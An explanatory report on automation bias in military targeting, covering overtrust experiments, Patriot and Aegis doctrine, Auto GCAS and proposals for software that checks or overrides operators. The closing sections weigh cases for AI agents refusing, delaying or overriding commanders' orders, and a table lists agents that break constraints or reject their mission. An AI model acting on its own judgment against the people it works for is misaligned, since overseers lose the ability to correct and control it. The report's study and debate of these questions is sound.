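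Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond when an unreliable machine disagrees with them. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each image as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which kind it was, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it was fallible, and it disagreed with them at random half the time.

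In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases when the robot disagreed. The accuracy of their identifications fell from 72.1% at first to 53.8% after a disagreement. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed the decision in 66.7% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and those who reversed their decision had been less sure of their first answer.

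The test was harsh because participants never learned whether an answer was right and could check the robot's advice only against their memory. They had no direct way to discover that the advice was worthless. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military identification, and their participants were not soldiers. The experiment is best read as showing what people do when they are unsure and have no independent evidence. A tired analyst with a blurred image and no second source may be in much the same position.

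Two later studies used cadets. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command post. The cadets then had to weigh soldiers' lives against those of civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their choice again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice.

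The question had no right answer, so the study measured influence, not error detection. Because every cadet received advice, the study can't show how many would have changed their minds just because they were asked again. Still, the robot was about as persuasive as the human. If people defer to a confident colleague as readily as to a machine, adding a human adviser won't necessarily protect a commander from bad advice.

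The most encouraging result comes from the 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues. In 2025, they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, then compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the 2022 survey. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials where the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups in a statistical model. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing, while civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

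Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They call this algorithm aversion, which means discarding good machine advice in favour of one's own judgement. The trial counts suggest that these figures are too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice in many rounds where the AI had confirmed their correct answer and they had nothing to change.

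The difference between cadets and civilians is better supported, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians and were much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%. The difference remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but the model could not adjust for the year or for the kind of person who applies to West Point.

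Differences in design help explain the gap between roughly 60% in one experiment and 8% in another. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed, and their participants had nothing to check it against, whereas the cadets had a guide and could see the aircraft. A command that wants its reviewers to resist bad advice should probably first consider whether they have an independent way to check it.

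None of these experiments tested whether people notice what a machine fails to report. Failing to notice an omission may be the more dangerous form of automation bias in targeting, because when the software misses a civilian, the reviewer gets no alert to question. The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than a useful system's would be. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more overreliance errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so a reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row may be likely to miss an error in the next one.

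### Patriot, Aegis and the effect of doctrine

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track incoming missiles and aircraft with radar. Both have a mode in which the software selects threats and a person fires, and another in which the system fires unless a person halts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses them to show how two organisations can supervise similar technology very differently.

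During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the units misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave operators very little time to react. A later official review found that the operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the mission. Critics also faulted the training for drilling crews in routines rather than judgement. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews further reason to trust it.

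In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot system was not in automatic mode. It misidentified an aircraft, and a person confirmed the engagement. The crew's training and habits had led them to give that approval almost by reflex.

The Navy gives people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. Crews can switch on individual functions, such as automatic identification or the removal of weather clutter. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning and told crews to send aircraft to look. If there was no time for that and the contact had not responded correctly, crews had to assume it was an enemy, so scepticism about a machine can also lead people to fire.

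In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to the analysis that Kahn and colleagues cite, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and expected an attack, overrode the system and reported a descending military aircraft.

The comparison supports the claim that doctrine and training shape how people use a system, but it can't establish which approach is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart in different circumstances, and nobody can compute an error rate without knowing how many engagements each system handled correctly. Patriot crews also had reason to favour speed, since taking a few seconds to think could let a ballistic missile through. A sensible rule would allow automatic fire against missiles but require a stricter identification procedure for aircraft.

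### One person and many drones

Supervising several drones adds a problem that Patriot crews mostly did not have, because the supervisor must keep moving between machines. Researchers on human-robot interaction estimate the number that one person can handle with a ratio called fan-out:

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone + time it then needs from the operator) ÷ time it needs from the operator

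If a drone can fly for four minutes without help and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle five drones. If a better autopilot extends the four minutes to 19, one person can handle 20. These numbers are upper limits because they assume that no two drones need help at the same time. If three need help at once, the last waits two minutes.

The calculation covers only flying, and targeting takes far more of an operator's time. If each of the 20 drones finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator receives two a minute. If an adequate check takes two minutes, the checks alone require four people working without a pause, and flying requires a fifth. An armed force that advertises one operator for 20 drones may therefore have enough people to fly them but far too few to make the targeting decisions, which matter most.

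Defence against a mass attack is harder still. If 40 drones arrive within 60 seconds and a person needs five seconds to check each one, a single operator can check only 12, whether the system requires approval for every shot or fires unless the operator objects. The other 28 drones get through if approval is required, whereas a system that fires by default engages them unchecked.

Firing without a human check is often the better choice for interceptors such as Ukraine's Octopus, partly because the attack drones they target carry no crew. It is much harder to defend in strikes against people or vehicles. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said they leave the final strike to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of them, said automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets on the Ukrainian front because of camouflage. He still wants to reduce the human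 element in the operator's job, and thinks autonomy suits large offensives against targets in the open.

### Can an approval button amount to control?

In September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that people who make the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation quickly enough. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that when AI speeds up a strike, it becomes difficult to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

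Others think that an armed force can restore control through training, better interfaces or a slower tempo. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and a scholar of military ethics, called for more AI education across the armed forces and special training for people who work with targeting systems. The results from West Point make it plausible that training would help, although nobody has yet shown that a course in AI causes officers to catch more errors. Even with training, a reviewer who has only 20 seconds can do very little.

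Interface designers can make reviewers think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation, or showing advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals in an earlier study by other researchers, but whether they would work in combat is unknown. There is at least a good argument for required deliberation, since a person who has already studied the image can compare the recommendation with their own judgment.

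Slowing the tempo is the most direct remedy and the one armed forces will like least. The Cipher Brief proposes reserving human approval for slow, grave decisions and leaving fast defensive ones to supervised autonomy, which would use people where they have time to be useful. But the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy lists "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims, and a commander who limits strikes to the number that staff can properly review gives up some of the speed that justified buying the software.

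Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-second override is the least reliable safeguard. In his example, an operator must judge whether a white van carries combatants or civilians. Designers could, in principle, give a model the same cues the operator would use, such as the van's movements and its distance from known threats. If the situation is too new for the model, Santoro sees no reason to expect a stressed operator to do better. He would have people decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing single decisions.

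This argument is strong when the operator sees only what the software sees, but much weaker when the operator has information the software lacks. The hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison was standing in the street, whereas an analyst who approves a target on a screen has no such view. The case for a human check therefore depends a good deal on whether the person has a separate source of information, such as a patrol, a phone call or a newer photograph.

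Santoro's operators would also need a way to know that a system has begun to fail. Mysyshyn wants tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system. A command could also measure the catch rate by planting known false recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security similarly projects fake images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. In a targeting system, engineers would have to guarantee that the system could never send a planted target to a weapon, so exercises are the obvious place to start.

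## How can an AI agent monitor people and intervene?

An AI agent can compare what people are doing with information they may have missed. Its response can range from showing them a fact to taking over the controls. Since 2014, software on US F-16 fighters has taken control when pilots were about to fly into the ground.

### Six kinds of intervention

| Intervention | Example | What the machine must sense | Cost of a false alarm |
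|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Show a planner that a map marks a clinic at the target's coordinates | The coordinates and a current map | A few seconds of attention |
| Warn | Tell a pilot to climb because another aircraft is too close | The hazard and the time left to avoid it | Distraction, and less attention to the next warning |
| Demand re-verification | Ask a lawyer to look again at a plan that has changed since the legal review | Which version each person approved and what has changed | Some of an expert's time |
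| Delay | Hold a target until a second officer has reviewed it | The possible error and how long the target will stay in reach | A lost target, or troops left under fire |
| Decline to act | Refuse to release a weapon over a red cross | Whether a protected object is really there | A failed attack |
| Take over | Pull an aircraft out of a dive | The hazard, the aircraft's position and a safe way out | A pilot without control at a dangerous moment |

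Airliners already combine the first two. Their collision-avoidance equipment tells pilots about nearby traffic and, when necessary, directs them to keep or increase their distance from it, according to US Senate testimony by the airline association A4A. The equipment works independently of air traffic control, so it can still help when a controller makes a mistake.

The table's order is only a rough guide to how much power each intervention gives the machine. For example, if a missile launcher will drive away in five minutes, a ten-minute delay has the same effect as a refusal.

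The harm done by false alarms largely determines which intervention makes sense, and software that is accurate enough to issue warnings may be far too inaccurate to veto strikes. Suppose that planners nominate 1,000 targets and that five of them contain a clinic everyone has missed. Software that finds four of the five clinics and wrongly flags 2% of the other targets would raise 24 flags, 20 of them false. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to check each flag, the command finds four clinics with only four hours of work. But the same software would stop 20 lawful attacks if every flag blocked a strike.

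### How an F-16 takes control from its pilot

In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a training flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 made a turn of more than 8 g and lost consciousness. The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, radioed the student to recover as the jet fell within seconds from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The jet then rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off. O'Sullivan did not know whether the student or the software had recovered the jet until they watched the cockpit recording.

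The software was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Engineers built it to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to respond. The US Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 people this way between 1992 and 2004, according to Fabara's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, set out how the system works:

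1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. Software projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground from the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a crash is imminent, the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the danger has passed.

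The calculation includes a model of the recovery itself, because what matters is whether the aircraft could still climb away.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They gave so many unnecessary warnings that some pilots turned them off, and an unconscious pilot could not respond. A US defence safety review in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite the many warning systems added. Warnings have worked much better in airliners. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, credits them with a 98% fall in such accidents over two decades. One likely reason is that airline crews rarely fly close to mountains on purpose. They also have a second pilot and don't make turns that knock people out.

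Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to intervene because pilots would not accept it otherwise. To find out how long it had to wait, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Previous designers had used height above the ground to judge whether a recovery came too early. The tests showed that time was a better measure, and that one time limit suited all aircraft. A recovery is acceptable if it begins no more than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a hard pull-up would only just miss the ground.

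A margin set in time works better than a fixed height because the height an aircraft needs depends on how fast it is descending. In a dive that loses 200 metres a second, 1.5 seconds is 300 metres of height, but in a gentle descent of 10 metres a second it is 15 metres. A fixed height would be either too low for the dive or far too high for the descent. The 1.5 seconds also has to cover every error in the map, the navigation and the model of the recovery. If those errors called for a margin of two seconds, the designers would have to choose between annoying pilots and accepting some crashes.

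*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes third because pilots would soon turn off a system that maneuvered aircraft sharply when they were not in danger. The engineers would therefore have accepted some crashes to prevent unnecessary interventions.

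Pilots keep considerable control over Auto GCAS. Two arrow-shaped marks on the display move together as a recovery approaches, so a conscious pilot can see it coming. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time or switch the system off beforehand. A disoriented pilot can also start a recovery by hand. Auto GCAS is good evidence that a machine can rescue someone who has stopped functioning, but it is much weaker evidence about conflicts between a machine and a competent person, because a conscious pilot can overrule it.

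### How well it has worked

Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. The latest count from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. An older AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives a slightly higher figure of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The head of its Israeli branch repeated that figure as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is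 also about to install it on two types of jet.

These counts of saves are more reliable than most, because an unconscious pilot a few seconds from hitting the ground will almost certainly die without intervention. Usually, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The counts leave out unwanted recoveries, which matter for judging the system's drawbacks.

*Trust in Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots, who came to trust the system slowly. In the first year trust was "moderate at best", and some units flew with the system off. By the third year it was very high and universal among those who took part. Pilots had by then seen the videos of colleagues being saved, and more of them seem to have experienced a recovery themselves. Only 77 pilots completed the third survey, compared with 142 for the first, so some of the change may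 reflect who answered. Still, the videos are a plausible reason for the increase, because they let sceptical pilots see that the system was right.

Too much trust would also be a problem. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the display marks to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, treating a safety system as a combat tool. A test director quoted in AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights* told pilots to fly as if the system were not there.

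The system also depends on the aircraft's other equipment. After a Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor pointed out that the system would not have worked if the mission computer had failed, because it takes its data from that computer. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) also describes a near-accident a month earlier, in which a Taiwanese pilot passed out and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a wingman's radio calls woke him. Radio calls had not worked for O'Sullivan's student. An armed force would ideally have both backups, so that a wingman can still help if the jet's computer fails and the software can still recover the jet if the pilot doesn't wake up.

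### Why targeting is harder

Deciding when to intervene is unusually simple for Auto GCAS. No pilot wants to hit the ground, so the software never has to weigh one aim against another. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, engineers can predict how an F-16 will fly over the next few seconds, and climbing is nearly always safe.

Targeting lacks most of this. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), points out that some objects become lawful targets only because of how an enemy uses them or means to use them, and that recognising this depends on subtle contextual cues. People are even harder to assess, because their legal protection can change rapidly before a strike. A fighter who is wounded or surrenders may look much the same to a drone's sensors as he did ten seconds earlier. Opponents also hide and deceive.

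Strike decisions also have no equivalent of the F-16's recovery climb. Holding fire is safe when the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but it can lead to deaths when the target is a gun that is shelling a village. Feedback is also poor, because after a cancelled strike nobody may ever learn whether the building held rockets or patients, whereas the F-16's recording shows whether the recovery was necessary.

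A targeting check should raise any objection as early as it can, then run again shortly before the strike in case the facts have changed. If the target might be a clinic, someone has to find a newer image or call a unit nearby, which takes minutes at least. That is too slow for the last-second timing of Auto GCAS, which works because its remedy takes seconds and needs no discussion.

Some military tasks lie between the two. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes a project to have AI steer fighters away from surface-to-air missiles, much as Auto GCAS steers them away from the ground. The hazard is as clear and the pilot wants to avoid it as much, but a missile can turn to follow the aircraft, which makes the last safe moment harder to predict. In targeting, the nearest equivalent to the ground is probably a fixed boundary,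 such as a border or the fence of a known hospital, because software can check coordinates against it without judging anyone's intentions.

### Software that would hold fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious check in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

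The governor first turns sensor data into statements, such as "the target is in a cemetery". It then compares these with prohibitions (what the weapon must never do) and obligations (what its orders require), both drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. If an attack passes this test, the governor looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would achieve the military purpose with the least harm to civilians. If every option would cause too much harm, it withholds fire.

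Arkin's team built a prototype and ran it in a computer simulation. One scenario followed a real case from 2006, in which US forces in Afghanistan held fire on a Taliban gathering because it was in a cemetery. The governor also withheld fire in the simulation. This shows that software can apply such rules once it has the facts. In the field, most of the difficulty is getting the facts, and a governor that misclassifies a funeral as a column of fighters will apply the rules for the wrong situation, even if it makes no other error. The harm calculation is also doubtful, because somebody has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify before the software can compare the two.

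Arkin designed the governor for a robot, but the same filter could check a human's orders before they reach a weapon.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much less demanding system, a "minimally-just" weapon that would only avert attacks on targets that are plainly off limits, namely protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites and people signalling surrender. It would not judge whether an attack is right. Galliott argues that fear of speculative future AI has kept armed forces from making their existing weapons more lawful. This is a good point. The design's main attraction is its modesty, because recognising a red cross on a roof is far easier than assessing proportionality.

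Parts of the design already exist. Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, told Region (2023) that she has worked with vision software that draws boxes around objects, including weapons, vehicles and protected symbols. An Australian product called Athena AI identifies hospitals and other protected objects in near real time and helps to build no-strike lists, according to a promotional profile in the engineering magazine Create. The profile includes the phrase "very high probabilities" but no error rate. Both systems inform people, whereas a weapon that can refuse to strike would need to recognize these objects on board, at speed and through smoke, and have the authority to abort or steer away.

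Enemies could exploit such a weapon by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) proposes an emblem that machines could recognise across several frequencies, and considers encrypting and authenticating the signal to prevent misuse. That might help with marked ambulances and hospitals, but it would not help a new clinic that has no transmitter.

A commander who knows that a missile will refuse to hit a hospital has a reason to check less thoroughly for hospitals, and may take the lack of a refusal as confirmation that there are none. Supporters can argue that such a missile adds little harm when it fails to detect a hospital's symbol, because an ordinary missile would have struck anyway, but this holds only if people remain as careful as before.

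### Monitoring the operator

All of these designs monitor the aircraft or the target, but a machine can also monitor the person. The safety loop that Maathuis and Cools propose depends on a figure for the operator's mental workload. They set its starting value at 0.30 in their simulation, but a real headquarters would have to measure the workload.

Cameras can record where a person is looking and how long their eyelids stay closed, a common sign of drowsiness. Heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain change with mental effort. But none of these signals measures overload directly. Pupils also respond to light, and fear or caffeine can raise heart rate.

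In *Real-Time Assessment of Mental Workload Using Psychophysiological Measures and Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory used software to track the brain activity, eyes, heart and breathing of seven people doing computer tasks at two levels of difficulty. The software correctly identified rest 85% of the time, the easy tasks 82% and the hard tasks 86%. These results are impressive for the period, but the sample was small, and telling two fixed levels of difficulty apart is easier than recognising when an officer in a real crisis has reached their limit.

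Even accurate software can raise many false alarms. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 30 minutes of a ten-hour shift, and the software checks once a minute. If it detects 86% of the overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will raise about 26 correct alarms and 57 false ones. That is tolerable if a supervisor glances over at each alarm, but it would be maddening if every alarm took work away from the operator.

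A system that infers a person's condition from indirect signs can also be wrong. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and its Garmin Autoland system took over and landed it, the first time the system had done so in service. It activated because of the loss of pressure, which normally means that the people on board will soon pass out. But the pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, AIN (2026) reports, and they chose to leave the system on. The error did no harm because landing was safe and the pilots could have stopped the system.

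How targeting staff use their screens may be a better signal than physiological data such as brainwaves. Software can detect that an officer approved a strike without opening the latest image, or that the time spent on each file has fallen from four minutes to 30 seconds since midnight. Neither fact proves carelessness, since the officer may have seen the image on a colleague's screen. But both concern the decision itself, and the officer can understand and respond to them more easily than to a brainwave reading.

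The privacy and trust objections are strongest for bodily data. A heart sensor may reveal an illness, and an officer who expects the record to affect a promotion or a flying permit has a strong reason to cheat the sensor. A camera aimed at someone's eyelids is also unlikely to build the trust that Salas and colleagues thought monitoring needs. A command could keep such data only for the length of a shift, use it only to offer relief, and bar it from personnel files. But investigators would want this data after a disastrous strike. Commanders would have to settle that conflict before installing the sensors, because operators will not believe a promise of privacy that ends when an inquiry begins. Auto GCAS avoids the problem because it tracks the aircraft's path and collects no data about the pilot's body.

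### Tests of machines that correct people

The National Academies committee based its hopes for mutual backup mostly on research on human teams. Fewer studies have tested software that backs up a person, and the military examples are closer to demonstrations than experiments.

In one US test, an AI agent called Starsage acted as an air battle manager, the person who tracks aircraft and threats for pilots. When pilots reported their mission's progress, Starsage checked the reports against its sensors and the day's written orders before confirming that the required aircraft were in the air, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon conducts first test of AI air battle manager with U.S. pilots*. This is a simple form of the mutual monitoring that psychologists describe in human teams. The test shows that software can make this comparison during a flight, but not how often it would catch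 a pilot's mistake.

In an interview with Osborn (2025) for Warrior Maven, Colonel John Harvey, director of fires at US Army Pacific, described work on placing an AI agent inside the decision loop to help tell friend from foe. Osborn presents this as AI that scrutinises the decisions of other AI, which is some way from mutual oversight between people and AI. Harvey stressed that people must train the agent, keep updating it and make sure that it behaves as intended. The interview is first-hand evidence that Army officers have worked on the idea, but it contains no test results and no case in which the agent corrected a person.

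The best quantitative evidence comes from medicine. Robert Korom and colleagues, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for possible safety problems. Clinicians could overrule it. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

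OpenAI, which made the underlying model, helped to run the study, and patients in the two groups did not report significantly different outcomes. Still, the system monitors professionals and prompts them to correct real mistakes. Its interventions are at the mild end of the scale, where a false alarm takes a minute of a busy clinician's time. A clinician can also ask the patient another question, which an officer looking at a building from above cannot do.

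A military version of this experiment would be fairly easy to design. Staff in an exercise would work through target files, some with planted errors of the kind people make, such as a superseded map or a legal review of the wrong version. Only half the teams would have a software checker. The researchers would need to count the errors teams corrected, the sound decisions they changed after a false alarm, and the minutes spent on checking. They should also include a test in which the checker stops flagging errors halfway through, to see whether staff have stopped looking for errors themselves.

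## Should an AI agent be able to overrule a soldier or commander?

Auto GCAS takes control from an F-16 pilot only moments before a crash that the pilot wants to avoid. An AI agent that overruled a commander would instead block an order that the commander gave deliberately and still supported. There is a reasonable case for letting an agent do this briefly if a named officer can lift the block. The case is much weaker if nobody can lift it, and there is almost no case when a missile is 30 seconds away.

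### Why a machine might refuse

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners reported movement, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Software isn't affected by fatigue or by seeing a friend die. It makes mistakes too, but they may differ from those of an exhausted platoon leader, which makes it useful as a check.

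Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Their refusal protects people because a commander usually needs others to carry out an order. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and got some of the villagers flown out. If one officer could carry out a massacre with 50 drones that execute every command, there might be nobody to refuse. This is probably the best argument for building refusal into military software, and it gets stronger as armed forces replace people with machines.

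The duty to refuse unlawful orders is narrow, however. Soldiers generally have to presume that an order is lawful, and they can't refuse a strike just because they would have weighed the civilian harm a little differently. Software built on the same principle would refuse to fire on prisoners but would not reopen a proportionality assessment. A soldier who refuses a lawful order also risks a court martial, which discourages frivolous refusals. That deterrent doesn't work on software, so its designers would have to keep false refusals rare through testing.

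### Why a commander might object

Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues summarise it, gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability. Giving a machine a veto would reduce the commander's authority but not the responsibility or accountability. Officers have good reason to find this unfair, but commanders already lack full authority in some cases. Under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, a junior can stop a senior by refusing to take part. That rule works because a delay in handling a nuclear weapon is nearly always better than an unauthorised act, whereas a delay in a firefight can get people killed.

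A machine may also misread the scene. Ramos points out that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He uses the example to argue against machines that decide to kill, but it also counts against machines that can refuse, because soldiers might correctly recognise a bomber and find that their weapon won't fire. Ramos thinks that more data and computing power won't solve this problem in close combat. That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because his own platoon misread a scene despite air support and elite soldiers. Armed forces therefore need to measure how often, and in what circumstances, people and machines each make mistakes.

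An enemy who learns which signs make a weapon refuse will try to produce them. Soldiers differ, so a trick that fools one platoon may not fool the next, but it would probably fool every copy of the same model. Keeping the signs secret offers limited protection, because an enemy can capture weapons and see which of its vehicles survive.

### A machine that may only hold back

Under asymmetric authority, an AI agent may hold back or delay force but never start or widen it. Arkin's ethical governor, which can withhold a robot's fire, is an early design of this kind. This arrangement is attractive because people can usually correct a wrongful delay but cannot undo a missile strike.

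Suppose that a rocket launcher is parked 80 metres from a hospital and a commander orders a strike. The software finds the hospital on a current map and holds the strike for ten minutes so that a second officer can look. Let *p* be the probability that the objection is sound, *H* the number of deaths the hold prevents if it is, and *D* the number of deaths the delay causes if it isn't. The hold saves lives on average if:

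p × H > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D ÷ (H + D)

If a wrongful strike would kill 20 people and the launcher is idle, the delay might cause 0.2 deaths on average, so the hold is worthwhile if the software is right more than about 1% of the time. If the launcher is firing into a town and the delay would cause five deaths, the threshold rises to 20%. Software that is right in four out of 24 cases, or 17%, could justify holding the first strike but not the second. The calculation leaves out the law, which may forbid a strike regardless of the expected deaths.

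Holding back can even increase the harm. The launcher might move next to a school during those ten minutes, and a missile that aborts in flight could hit unintended people or buildings when it comes down.

The assumption that restraint is safe is even less true on a ship under attack. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds. At 900 metres a second it arrives in 28, and if the software holds fire for ten seconds, the crew loses more than a third of that time. If a wrongful hold would kill 200 sailors and a correct one would save 200 airline passengers, more than half of the software's holds would have to be correct for them to save more lives than they lost.

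But a ship's software should sometimes stop the crew from firing. An automatic hold might have saved Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down even though the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked it correctly. The software could block fire on a climbing aircraft in a civilian air corridor, but never on an object flying just above the sea at missile speed. The captain could lift the hold with a single action. The captain of the Vincennes might have lifted it, because he thought he was under attack.

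Asymmetric authority has another drawback at sea. If a captain wrongly orders the crew to hold fire while a missile approaches, the software must obey, and the crew may die. An automatic firing mode doesn't solve this, because the captain chooses that mode and can switch it off. The best defence of the rule is that an enemy who could trick software into overriding a hold-fire order could make a warship attack an airliner. But the rule would also let software only refuse to join in a massacre, not use force to stop one, as Thompson was prepared to do at My Lai when he told his crew to shoot any Americans who fired on the villagers he was rescuing.

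### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog that sees a car coming will refuse its handler's command to walk forward. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* for building this behavior, known as intelligent disobedience, into artificial teammates. In Mirsky's model, the agent has standing objectives, such as keeping its handler safe. It works out what the person wants now and how they plan to achieve it, then checks whether the plan conflicts with those objectives. If it does, the agent can propose another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the command. In the hospital case, it might suggest a smaller warhead or a strike after the launcher has driven away. Proposing alternatives and asking questions are the most useful parts of the model for a military staff, because they let the software respond to an order without simply obeying or refusing it.

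Mirsky grades disobedience by how much autonomy the agent has. The military examples below are hypothetical.

| Level | What disobedience means | Military example | Does it only restrain force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | None, though a fault can look like it | A launcher jams | Not applicable |
| L1: support | The agent interrupts or offers a correction without being asked | Software questions a coordinate | Yes |
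| L2: occasional autonomy | The agent ignores an unsafe instruction | A weapon does not release over a marked hospital | Yes |
| L3: limited autonomy | The agent takes control from a person for a time | Software steers a missile away from a bus | Usually |
| L4: full autonomy under constraints | The agent breaks a constraint | A drone leaves its assigned area to attack a launcher | No |
| L5: full autonomy | The agent rejects its mission | A planning agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | No |

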